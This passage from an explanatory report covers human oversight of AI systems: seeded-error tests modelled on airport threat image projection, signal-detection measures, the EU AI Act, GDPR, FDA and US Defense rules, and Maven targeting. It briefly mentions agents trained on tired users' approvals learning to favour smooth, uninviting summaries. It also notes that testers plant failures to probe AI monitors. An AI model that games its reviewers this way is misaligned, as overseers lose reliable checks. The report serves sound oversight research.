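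A change to the interface can raise one ratio and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only pointed to important features, and lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. Both estimates were very imprecise. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased appropriate reliance overall by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the interface displayed the advice. But they did not help people catch wrong advice, which people overrode in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them. The overall gain came from following correct advice more often.

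On most approval screens, operators do not enter a first answer, so these ratios are better suited to training exercises. For live commands, the catch rate and the wrongful rejection rate are the nearest substitutes.

### Sensitivity and bias

An operator's catch rate can rise because they have become better at recognising bad commands or merely because they reject more commands overall. Signal detection theory separates these causes by measuring *sensitivity*, which is how well a person distinguishes bad commands from sound ones, and *bias*, which is how much evidence of trouble they require before rejecting a command. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who supervise AI.

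*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas. With *H* for the catch rate and *F* for the wrongful rejection rate:

- sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- bias: *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent about 1 and 16 per cent about −1. A higher *d′* means the operator is better at telling bad commands from good ones. A positive *c* means the operator is reluctant to reject commands, and a negative *c* means the operator rejects them readily. The following figures are invented.

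| Operator | Catch rate | Wrongful rejection rate | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Bias (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| After a warning to be suspicious | 90% | 19% | 2.16 | −0.20 |
| After learning to check permits | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 0.18 |

The warning and the lesson produce the same catch rate, but the operator made suspicious by the warning refuses about 38 of the shift's 198 sound commands, while the operator who has learned to check permits still refuses about ten. Because a shift has only two harmful commands, suspicion leads to about 70 additional refusals of sound commands for each additional harmful command stopped.

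Bias can also shift unintentionally. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that an AI recommendation changes how much evidence people consider sufficient, and that this change may not show up in accuracy scores. When people used tools that helped them examine hypotheses, they required about as much evidence as they did without AI.

The formulas fail when an operator catches everything or nothing, because *z* is then infinite. The usual correction adds half a catch and one trial, so 20 catches out of 20 become 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6 per cent. A larger problem is that two harmful commands a shift are too few to measure an operator's performance, and the organisation may never find out about the ones the operator missed. It therefore needs to plant bad commands itself.

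### How airports plant weapons in suitcases

A *seeded error* is a bad command that testers harmlessly place among real ones. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to a 1964 discussion of radar operators and industrial inspectors. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing scanners that would insert pictures of guns and other weapons into scans of passengers' bags.

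Airports call this *threat image projection*. The software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the scans of 1 to 4 per cent of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the scan again without it, in case the bag also contains a real threat. If it was not, staff inspect the bag. The system records every projection the screener misses.

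*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, provides the best evidence on whether the scores reflect how well screeners detect real threats. The study analysed almost 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the scores with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners stopped 79 per cent of these items on average. A projection score one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 50 per cent higher odds of passing a covert test.

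The scores therefore help distinguish stronger screeners from weaker ones, but they overestimate how many real weapons screeners find. Screeners did better on projections than on real items, probably because some projections look artificial. At one international airport, screeners considered about a third of the projections unrealistic. Average scores also rose over the four years. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have come to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10 per cent of the images each year.

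The airport's system also counted rejected bags without separating false alarms from bags that broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. Buser and colleagues could therefore calculate catch rates but not sensitivity or bias. Designers of AI interfaces can avoid this gap by recording false alarms separately.

### Seeding errors among AI commands

Pistillo and colleagues recommend similar tests for the people who review AI agents' work inside AI companies. They point out that US clinical laboratories already have to process samples whose results only the regulator knows. Outside testers have planted failures to see what AI companies' automated monitors miss, but no company has published such a test of the human reviewers behind those monitors. Anthropic's planted-command study tested paid users of a product, whose job differs from that of these reviewers.

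**Choosing the errors.** Past incidents and near misses are the best starting point. In the control room, testers could swap two digits in a switch number, use an old load reading or propose switching on a line where a crew is working. The operator must be able to discover the mistake. If the crew's work permit doesn't appear in any record the operator can reach, a miss reveals a fault in the data, and testers can't use it to judge the operator's attention.

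Catch rates depend heavily on how difficult the errors are. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of hidden defects that people fixed ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another, so an organisation could get almost any catch rate by choosing which errors to include. It should decide the mix of errors before the test begins. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library of items that represent what screeners have to find. The test also needs sound commands that look odd, because otherwise an operator who rejected everything unusual would get a perfect score.

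The seeded command should appear only on the operator's screen, where the approval button records the answer and sends nothing to the network. As a backup, the control system should refuse any command that carries a test label. The operator's reaction can also do damage. For example, an operator who believes an invented repair crew is in danger might disconnect a factory to protect the crew. The interface should therefore reveal the test as soon as the operator answers, and a test supervisor should be ready to stop any other action the operator takes while checking the command. Testing should pause during storms. If testers cannot make an error safe on the live system, they should use a simulator, even though operators will then know they are being tested.

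**Setting the frequency.** The airport that Buser and colleagues studied aimed to project threat images into 2.9 per cent of bags. At that rate, the control-room operator would see about six seeded errors per shift and spend six minutes checking them. The seeded errors would also make bad commands more common, which may itself raise the catch rate, as extra targets did in visual-search experiments by Becker and colleagues. If so, the measured catch rate holds only while the seeding continues, and an organisation that seeds errors for a month and then stops will catch a smaller share of bad commands afterwards than it reported.

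**Blinding.** Operators should know that they will be tested but not when, so software can schedule the tests at random. Seeded commands must match real ones in wording, layout and speed of arrival. Even so, Pistillo and colleagues expect such tests to overstate real performance, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. An operator may also dismiss a real bad command as another test. To prevent this, airports treat every alarm as real unless the system identifies it as a test projection, and a control room should do the same.

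**Giving feedback.** An operator who misses a seeded error should see straight away what was wrong and where the evidence was. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 28 per cent of the hidden defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing their results. The experiment had no group without feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The alertness that follows a mistake may also be brief. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure by the agent, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. With so few cases, the size of the drop is very uncertain, but it is a reason to give feedback frequently rather than in an annual exercise.

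Some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their scores. This gives people a reason to care about the test, but an operator who fears punishment for a miss can protect their score by rejecting every doubtful command. Managers who reward or penalise operators for their catch rate should also take wrongful rejections into account.

What the test measures also depends on where the errors are seeded. In the earlier example, the filter holds 90 per cent of harmful commands for the operator, who stops 70 per cent of those. Errors seeded after the filter would test only the operator and give a catch rate of 70 per cent, while errors seeded before it would test the filter and operator together and give 63 per cent. Testing at both points shows whether the filter or the operator needs attention.

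### How much 14 out of 20 can prove

Suppose operators catch 14 of 20 seeded errors. The catch rate is 70 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 48 to 85 per cent, so the operators may be missing anywhere from about one in seven bad commands to half of them. This isn't enough evidence to claim that they catch at least two-thirds.

The total can also conceal a serious weakness. If the operators caught all ten wrong switch numbers but only four of ten hidden permits, their overall catch rate would be 70 per cent even though they missed most of the permits. With ten trials, the interval for the permit catch rate runs from about 17 to 69 per cent.

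The following table gives the number of seeded errors needed for more precise claims. The first two rows assume a true catch rate of about 70 per cent.

| Claim | Seeded errors needed |
|---|---|
| The catch rate, to within 10 percentage points either way | About 80 |
| The catch rate, to within 5 points either way | About 320 |
| A catch rate of at least 90 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence | 29, if operators miss none |
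| A fall from 80 to 70 per cent, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting it | About 290 before and 290 after |

Completing 80 trials takes 80 shifts at one seeded error per shift, or 20 shifts at four. Pooling results from several operators is quicker and may be enough to judge an interface, but the calculations above assume that trials are independent. Twenty answers from one inattentive person give less information about a team than two answers from each of ten people.

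Judging individuals takes even more data. Buser and colleagues measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. When the average score was below 90 per cent, about 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups. For decisions that affect someone's job, they cite a recommended minimum of 0.8, which took 214 projections on average, and an ideal of 0.9, which took 481. When nearly everyone scored highly, more of the remaining differences were due to chance, so even more projections were needed. A control room that seeds one error per shift should not discipline anyone based on a year's results.

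### Finding out why an operator missed an error

A catch rate of 70 per cent does not explain why operators missed the other 30 per cent of bad commands. A framework from a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, helps explain the misses. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out the framework and defines oversight as effective when it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It describes a loop in which people monitor the system, assess the risk, decide and intervene, with three preconditions for monitoring and two for intervention. The following table turns each precondition into a question about a missed error, with invented answers for switch 31.

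| Question | Why the operator missed the error | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Was the information available? | The permit database was offline | Hold such commands until it returns |
| Did the operator notice it? | The permit appeared below a dozen alarms | Move it beside the command |
| Did the operator interpret it correctly? | The operator took "no access" to mean "no permits" | Change the wording |
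| Was the operator able to act? | A veto needed a supervisor's password | Give the operator the authority |
| Was the intervention feasible? | The countdown ended during the check | Add a hold button |

Telling the operator to concentrate would not fix any of these problems. An earlier analysis by Sterz and colleagues adds that the person must be able to keep paying attention and must want to reduce the risk. A bored operator does not meet the first condition, and one whose bonus depends on speed may not meet the second.

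Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into three layers: operators work in real time, engineers look for patterns over days or weeks, and compliance staff check that the organisation meets its obligations. Seeded errors connect these layers, because when operators miss several similar ones, engineers have a specific problem to fix. The framework includes a template for recording who does what, which its developers tried on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling in the template revealed a risk that two people with the same duty would each leave it to the other. These exercises only documented oversight, so they do not show that organisations using the template catch more errors.

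*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways an auditor could check human oversight. With a checklist, the auditor records whether there is a stop button and whether staff have had training on automation bias. This is cheap, but a control room could tick every item even if its operators never caught a bad command. In an empirical test, staff supervise the system for a set period while the auditor counts how often they detect errors, intervene when necessary and override bad outputs correctly. The test requires people who know how to run experiments, and its results may not carry over to another workplace. Nobody has settled how often to repeat it after the system or the staff change.

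Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, using an empirical test where a checklist gives no clear answer. This order makes sense because a checklist can reveal a disconnected stop button without a test of 80 seeded errors. But where a single bad command can kill someone, a completed checklist is a poor reason to skip the test. Some failures are also hard to seed because people disagree about what counts as a failure. Testers know that switching onto a repair crew is wrong, but a planted "unfair" hiring decision may have no agreed answer.

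### Whether supervising erodes the skill it needs

A good test result can go out of date as operators lose practice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) that this is a general problem with AI agents, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who approves an agent's work no longer gathers evidence, compares explanations or solves the problem from the beginning. Operators therefore stop practising the skills they need to recognise bad work, and newcomers may never acquire them.

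The paper contains no new data. It draws on research linking prolonged AI use to weaker skills and critical thinking, on programmers' accounts of losing touch with code they have to review, and on early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Much of this evidence concerns people using AI to do a task rather than supervising it, and brain connectivity does not measure how often operators catch bad commands. The argument is plausible and agrees with Bainbridge's account of industrial operators, but the evidence does not establish how much skill supervisors of AI agents lose, or how quickly.

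Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour smooth summaries over ones that prompt users to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues would train on approvals only after auditing them against an independent measure of oversight. Seeded errors could provide that measure.

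They propose several remedies, and the support for them is uneven:

- **Planned friction** includes cognitive forcing, which helped in the 2021 meal-planning experiment but not in the heart-sound study, and prompts that ask operators what would change their minds. Both studies measured immediate decisions and neither tested whether friction preserves skill over months.
- **Breaks and rotation** have some support from airports. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, cites a study in which screeners' hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. The EU limits X-ray inspection to 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes how little anyone knows about performance over longer periods. This is evidence about fatigue. Rotation would protect skill only if operators spent some of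 the time doing the work themselves.
- **Practice without AI** addresses skill loss most directly but has the least direct evidence. In the programming experiment, beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. That suggests that supervisors need skill in the underlying task. With six beginners and seven advanced programmers, it cannot indicate how much practice would maintain it.
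- **Planted errors** can show when an operator needs a break or retraining. The airport data support them as a measure of performance, though not as proof that they prevent decline.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring operators is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data for other purposes. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen.

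A control room could test the argument on its own staff. It could randomly assign half of its operators to plan switching by hand for one shift a month, then compare the two groups' catch rates and their ability to write a safe plan without the AI system. Detecting a difference between catch rates of 80 and 70 per cent would take about 290 seeded errors in each group. The test would need new errors of equal difficulty throughout the year, because operators who recognised old ones could keep a steady score while getting worse at finding new mistakes.

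## What laws and official rules require

The four influential rules in the following table require that people be able to understand, review or override what a system produces, but mostly leave organisations to work out how to show that people can do so. None sets a minimum catch rate for operators or specifies how long they must have to intervene.

| Rule | What it demands | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
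|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Operators can understand the system, override it and stop it | Providers of high-risk AI systems | In force, but applies to high-risk systems only from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation, Article 22 | No important decision about a person by automated means alone, with exceptions | Organisations that process personal data | Has applied since May 2018 |
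| US Food and Drug Administration guidance on clinical decision support | Clinicians can independently review the basis of a recommendation, if the software is to escape regulation as a medical device | Makers of clinical software, as non-binding advice on a binding statute | January 2026 version |
| US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 | Commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force | The department itself | Issued in 2012, revised in January 2023 |

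### What Article 14 requires of an interface

The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets its strictest requirements for *high-risk* systems. These include AI safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices (Annex I), and AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and running electricity networks (Annex III). Article 14 requires the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Article 26 requires the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

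The following table applies Article 14's list of what those people must be able to do to the invented control room.

| Article 14 | In the control room |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | Know that it cannot read the permit database |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that a sensible-looking command may still be wrong |
| Interpret its output correctly | Distinguish "no permits found" from "no access to permits" |
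| Disregard, override or reverse an output | Keep switch 31 open |
| Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | Stop the switching without leaving the network half changed |

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate" and do not generally require consent. Baum and Laux class the oversight in Article 14 as corrective, which means a veto can satisfy it. They add that the person must also be prepared and able to use the veto. The article does not specify whether the operator must be able to act before execution. But its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks, and an undo button that works only after switch 31 has injured someone would do little to serve that aim.

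When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as by picking out a face in a crowd, Article 14 bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match in these fields can do great harm.

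The control-room system might not count as high-risk. Annex III covers safety components in the supply of electricity, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed the definition of a safety component. Under its preamble, systems intended solely for purposes such as efficiency or performance optimisation do not have a "safety function". A supplier could therefore market the system as a way to reduce energy losses. However, the new definition also includes components whose failure endangers people or property, and software that can energise a line under repair seems to fit.

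Providers can also decide for themselves that a system listed in Annex III poses no significant risk. One ground is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that a system meant only to support a decision can still sway that decision through automation bias. The provider must document its own assessment, but no authority reviews it before the system reaches the market.

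Many other interfaces fall outside Article 14. A coding agent is not high-risk merely because it runs shell commands, and the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

### A later start and an unfinished standard

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the text as of 27 July 2026, shows no change to the article's wording. Many high-risk systems were due to come under the rules on 2 August 2026, but the EU published a postponement on 24 July. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I. The reasons given in the amending law are delays in technical standards, guidance and the appointment of national authorities.

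A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the rules until it significantly changes the design. For example, a supplier could install the control-room system in one network in November 2027 and sell the same version to others in 2029 without complying with Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

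The same law softened the duty, already in force, on staff *AI literacy*, the knowledge needed to use AI sensibly. Organisations must take measures to support it but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A training course could therefore meet the duty even if operators do not catch more errors afterwards.

The missing standards matter because Article 14 is so general. A company that follows a *harmonised standard*, a technical specification that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to have the main standards available by the end of 2026. The first one appeared in July, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), and took legal effect on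 14 October. It covers the provider's quality management, such as how the company organises and documents its work, but does not specify how an approval screen should behave.

The standard on human oversight was still a draft when DIN, Germany's standards body, published it in August for comment until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft's contents list includes clauses on reaction time, operator overload and cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. Other clauses cover testing for automation bias and the functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. These are the right subjects for an interface designer, but the headings alone do not show how demanding the final requirements will be.

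Until the standard is final, providers have to rely on interim advice such as the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. The Commission has promised guidelines on the high-risk requirements, but its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the standards process more transparent, as her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports. This would help outsiders see who decides, for example, how much reaction time is enough.

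### When a recommendation is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. The article covers loans and job applications but not switch 31, because closing a switch is not a decision about a person based on their data.

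Lawyers have widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a human in the loop. An organisation might therefore try to avoid the article's restrictions by having an employee approve each recommendation. The EU's Court of Justice made that much harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain their credit score. SCHUFA gave only general information about its method and argued that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

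The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. Otherwise, protection would have a gap, because the lender usually cannot explain a score that another company calculated. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can count as automated even if the employee has full authority to depart from the score. They also argue that this can happen even when the provider complies with Article 14 of the AI Act, because the score may still determine the outcome after the provider has built every required control and warned operators about automation bias.

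The court did not specify how much reliance on the score is too much. As with approvals in the control room, a high rate of agreement with the score does not show whether a lender's staff are checking it. The lender would have stronger evidence of checking if staff rejected wrong scores planted among the real ones.

The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) recommends that where operators rely heavily on a system's advice, the deployer should presume that the system is deciding and supervise it accordingly. It gives the example of a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to assess suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool.

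The paper also warns that a person who is present may not have the power to decide. Operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The paper does not interpret the law, so its presumption of automation is advice to deployers and does not extend the SCHUFA judgment.

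### Recommendations that clinicians can review

In US medicine, the operator's ability to check a recommendation helps determine which rules the software must meet. Congress decided in 2016 that some clinical decision support software is not a medical device. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, lists four criteria that this software must meet. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, it must work with ordinary medical information, and it must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently and not rely primarily on the recommendation.

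Software that fails any of the four can still be sold, but its maker generally has to meet the rules for medical devices. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists the January 2026 guidance as the final version, replacing one from September 2022. The main changes for an interface designer are as follows.

| Question | 2022 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| May the software give a single recommendation? | This generally failed the third criterion | The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met |
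| May clinicians use it for urgent decisions? | This failed the third criterion | Urgency mainly counts against the software under the fourth criterion |
| Where does automation bias matter? | In deciding whether the software only supports a clinician | In deciding whether a clinician can review its advice independently |

Lawyers disagree about whether the FDA still regulates software for time-critical decisions. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* says the FDA removed time pressure and automation bias as factors, while Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* says time-critical software is still a regulated device. An analysis in the National Law Review explains how both readings arose. The FDA deleted most of the language that automatically excluded such software under the third criterion, but left at least one sentence in place, possibly by oversight. It also added urgency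 and the level of automation to its discussion of the fourth criterion. A company that makes software for emergency rooms would be unwise to assume that it is exempt.

Moving urgency to the fourth criterion makes sense because a clinician choosing an antibiotic this afternoon can compare a recommendation with the patient's records, but one treating a cardiac arrest may have no time to look at anything else. According to the CITI Program, which trains researchers, clinicians should be shown information including the data behind the software, the results of clinical validation, known limitations and any missing or unusual inputs for the patient under the guidance. Showing that an input is missing serves the same purpose as displaying "permits not checked".

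Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers still counts as a device. That distinction fits the skin-disease study, in which people without medical training deferred most to a language model's explanations. Allowing single recommendations is harder to reconcile with the flight-planning experiment, where a ready-made route influenced pilots even though they had tools to find others. The National Law Review analysis notes that the FDA does not explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

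Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds that the new version keeps many existing policies, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) observe in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA issued it without first inviting public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

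### "Appropriate levels" of judgement over weapons

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons with autonomous functions allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US officials have described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning depends on the weapon and the situation. A commander may exercise that judgment when deciding where and when to switch a weapon on, so the directive does not require a person to approve each shot.

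The directive classifies weapons by the operator's role. A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. An *autonomous* weapon can select and attack targets by itself once someone activates it. An autonomous weapon is *operator-supervised* if an operator can stop an attack before it causes unacceptable damage.

The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, show the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. Humans therefore set the limits in advance, and the weapon needs their consent again to continue outside those limits.

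The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, if they target objects and not people. Supervisors have the least time to intervene in these cases, so much of the protection has to come from the limit on targets. That limit works only if the system classifies targets correctly, and Patriot misclassified the British Tornado in 2003.

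The directive is internal policy that the department can revise without a new law, so anyone relying on the 2023 wording should check for later amendments. Since December 2023, Congress has required the department to report any change within 30 days. The directive concerns weapons, and software that only recommends targets to a commander can influence an attack without being an autonomous weapon.

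### Can the law require awareness of a bias?

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a mismatch in requiring the provider to enable operators to stay aware of automation bias, when the bias also depends on workload, training and working conditions, which the deployer controls. In the control room, the supplier can design the approval screen, but the network company decides whether one person must handle 200 commands.

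Awareness of automation bias may also be the wrong thing to require. Training on the bias reduced only one of the two types of error among the students in Skitka's study. A provider might do even less and only add a warning to the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this would not satisfy Article 14, because the article requires oversight to be effective. They take this to mean that the measures must actually reduce the bias.

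Proving a violation would still be difficult. If an operator approves one bad command, the cause might be automation bias, a missing permit or an ordinary mistake. Psychologists usually need many decisions to detect a bias, but a court case may concern only one. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of the decision, including timestamps that show how long the operator spent on it. Fast approvals are weak evidence by themselves, since a simple, sound command may need only a glance.

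For some decisions, nobody can be certain what the unbiased answer was. Laux and Ruschemeier describe hiring software whose provider promises that women's selection rate will be at least 80 per cent of men's. The software selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's. A supervisor who accepts this result may have trusted the software too much, or may have examined the candidates and judged the process fair. The provider's threshold does not show which is true, because the supervisor also has to follow discrimination law, which relies less on fixed percentages.

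A law that targets only one bias may encourage the opposite error. A provider that fears liability for overreliance could show so many caveats that operators reject good advice, and the deployer and the people affected would suffer the consequences. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore want the technical standards to refer to the current state of research on all relevant biases. The draft oversight standard's clause on testing for automation bias could partly achieve this. Tests with deliberately planted errors would give a court many decisions with known answers to examine, instead of a single disputed one.

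### Green's objection and the replies to it

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, examined 41 such policies. He found that they assume people can do things that the evidence suggests they generally cannot, such as judging the quality of an algorithm's advice and overriding it when it is wrong. As a result, he argues, the policies do harm by making flawed systems seem acceptable. An agency can answer concerns about an unreliable algorithm by pointing to the employee who makes the final decision, and blame that employee when something goes wrong.

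Better technology may not remove the problem. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that more accurate systems earn more trust and so become harder to supervise. Research on rare targets also suggests this, because a more accurate system gives operators fewer errors to find. With fewer errors overall, however, a lower catch rate need not mean more harm.

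One reply to Green is that a rule can require effective oversight without assuming that it exists. Laux and Ruschemeier read Article 14 to mean that a system breaks the law if its operators cannot catch its errors, so having an operator is not a defence. In SCHUFA, the court similarly focused on the score's influence rather than the employee's formal authority. In US medicine, software is regulated more strictly if clinicians cannot independently review its advice. These rules answer Green only if someone checks whether oversight works in practice. The FDA's fourth criterion depends largely on what the maker intends and displays, so a regulator could accept a well-designed screen without knowing how often clinicians using it catch mistakes.

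Another reply is that people sometimes do provide the protection that Green doubts. The child-welfare workers who departed from wrong risk scores provided a check that would have been lost without them. But their success depended on having other records to consult, and a law that merely requires a person to be present does not guarantee access to such records.

Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its planned oversight works, before submitting both to public review and approval. He does not propose removing people from decisions. The demand for evidence could also apply to the control room. Before installing the system, the network company would have to show that its operators can discover a repair crew's permit in the time available. If they could not, the company would have to change the system or protect the crew another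 way, and could not count the operator's approval as a safeguard.

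## Target approval in the Maven Smart System

When critics question the use of AI in choosing military targets, the Pentagon answers that people make the decisions. Green would ask for evidence that those people can catch mistakes. US commanders use the Maven Smart System to find targets and assign weapons to them. It is a hard case because its operators work fast, a wrong approval can kill everyone in a building, and the Pentagon has disclosed little about the approval step.

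Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to search drone video for objects of interest with AI. Google worked on it first but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. The platform now combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS's figures imply about 80,000 users.

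### From a yellow box to a strike

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, publicly demonstrated the system in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* quotes his commentary, which begins with "left click, right click, left click" to turn an object on the map into a detection.

A computer-vision model usually finds the object first and draws a yellow box around it. An analyst checks that the object matches its label, then nominates it as a target. The software puts the details in a format the staff already know and adds the target to a board, according to another DefenseScoop article. Palantir compares its version, Target Workbench, to a Kanban board, on which office teams move tasks from column to column. In Target Workbench, the columns are the stages of approval.

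The system then proposes ways to strike the target and ranks the available aircraft or weapons. Once an authorised person has chosen one, the user can order the strike and watch its effects through the same feeds.

| Step | What a user can compare or change | What the public material leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The label, and which kinds of data the map shows | How often labels are wrong, and how often analysts correct them |
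| Nomination | Which targets go forward, and the intelligence attached to each | What evidence a target needs before it can advance |
| Course of action | The weapon or aircraft, by time to strike, distance and fuel | How the ranking treats danger to civilians |
| Approval | Whether the strike goes ahead | What the approving officer sees, and for how long |
| Tasking | Which unit receives the order | How late an officer can call the strike back |

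As officials describe it, target approval is consent, level 5 of the ten-level scale. But it may also be the last chance to intervene. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that once a person approves a target, parts of the platform can automatically connect the sensor that found it to the weapon that will hit it. In trials, a soldier approved targets and passed them on from a phone or tablet.

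Stanley said that staff used to move detections by hand among eight or nine systems. That was slow, and copying errors must have been common, but each transfer also happened to give someone a reason to look at the target again. In the same way, typing in their own clearances gave the pilots a reason to look at them again.

The choice of weapon is a non-final recommendation, since the user sees several ranked options and can compare them. In CSIS's account of the demonstrations, the user sees no such alternatives for the target itself. Time, distance and fuel help an officer decide how to strike a building, but not identify what it is. A menu that included "take a new picture first", with the delay it would cause, would let the officer check the building's identity, which matters more than the choice of weapon.

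### The longer route to a target list

These demonstrations begin with an object that a sensor has just found. Fixed sites, such as military bases, usually reach a commander by a longer route. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) sets out six steps, based on an account by Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*:

1. A commander asks for options.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools.
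3. A specialist matches targets with munitions.
4. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes.
5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
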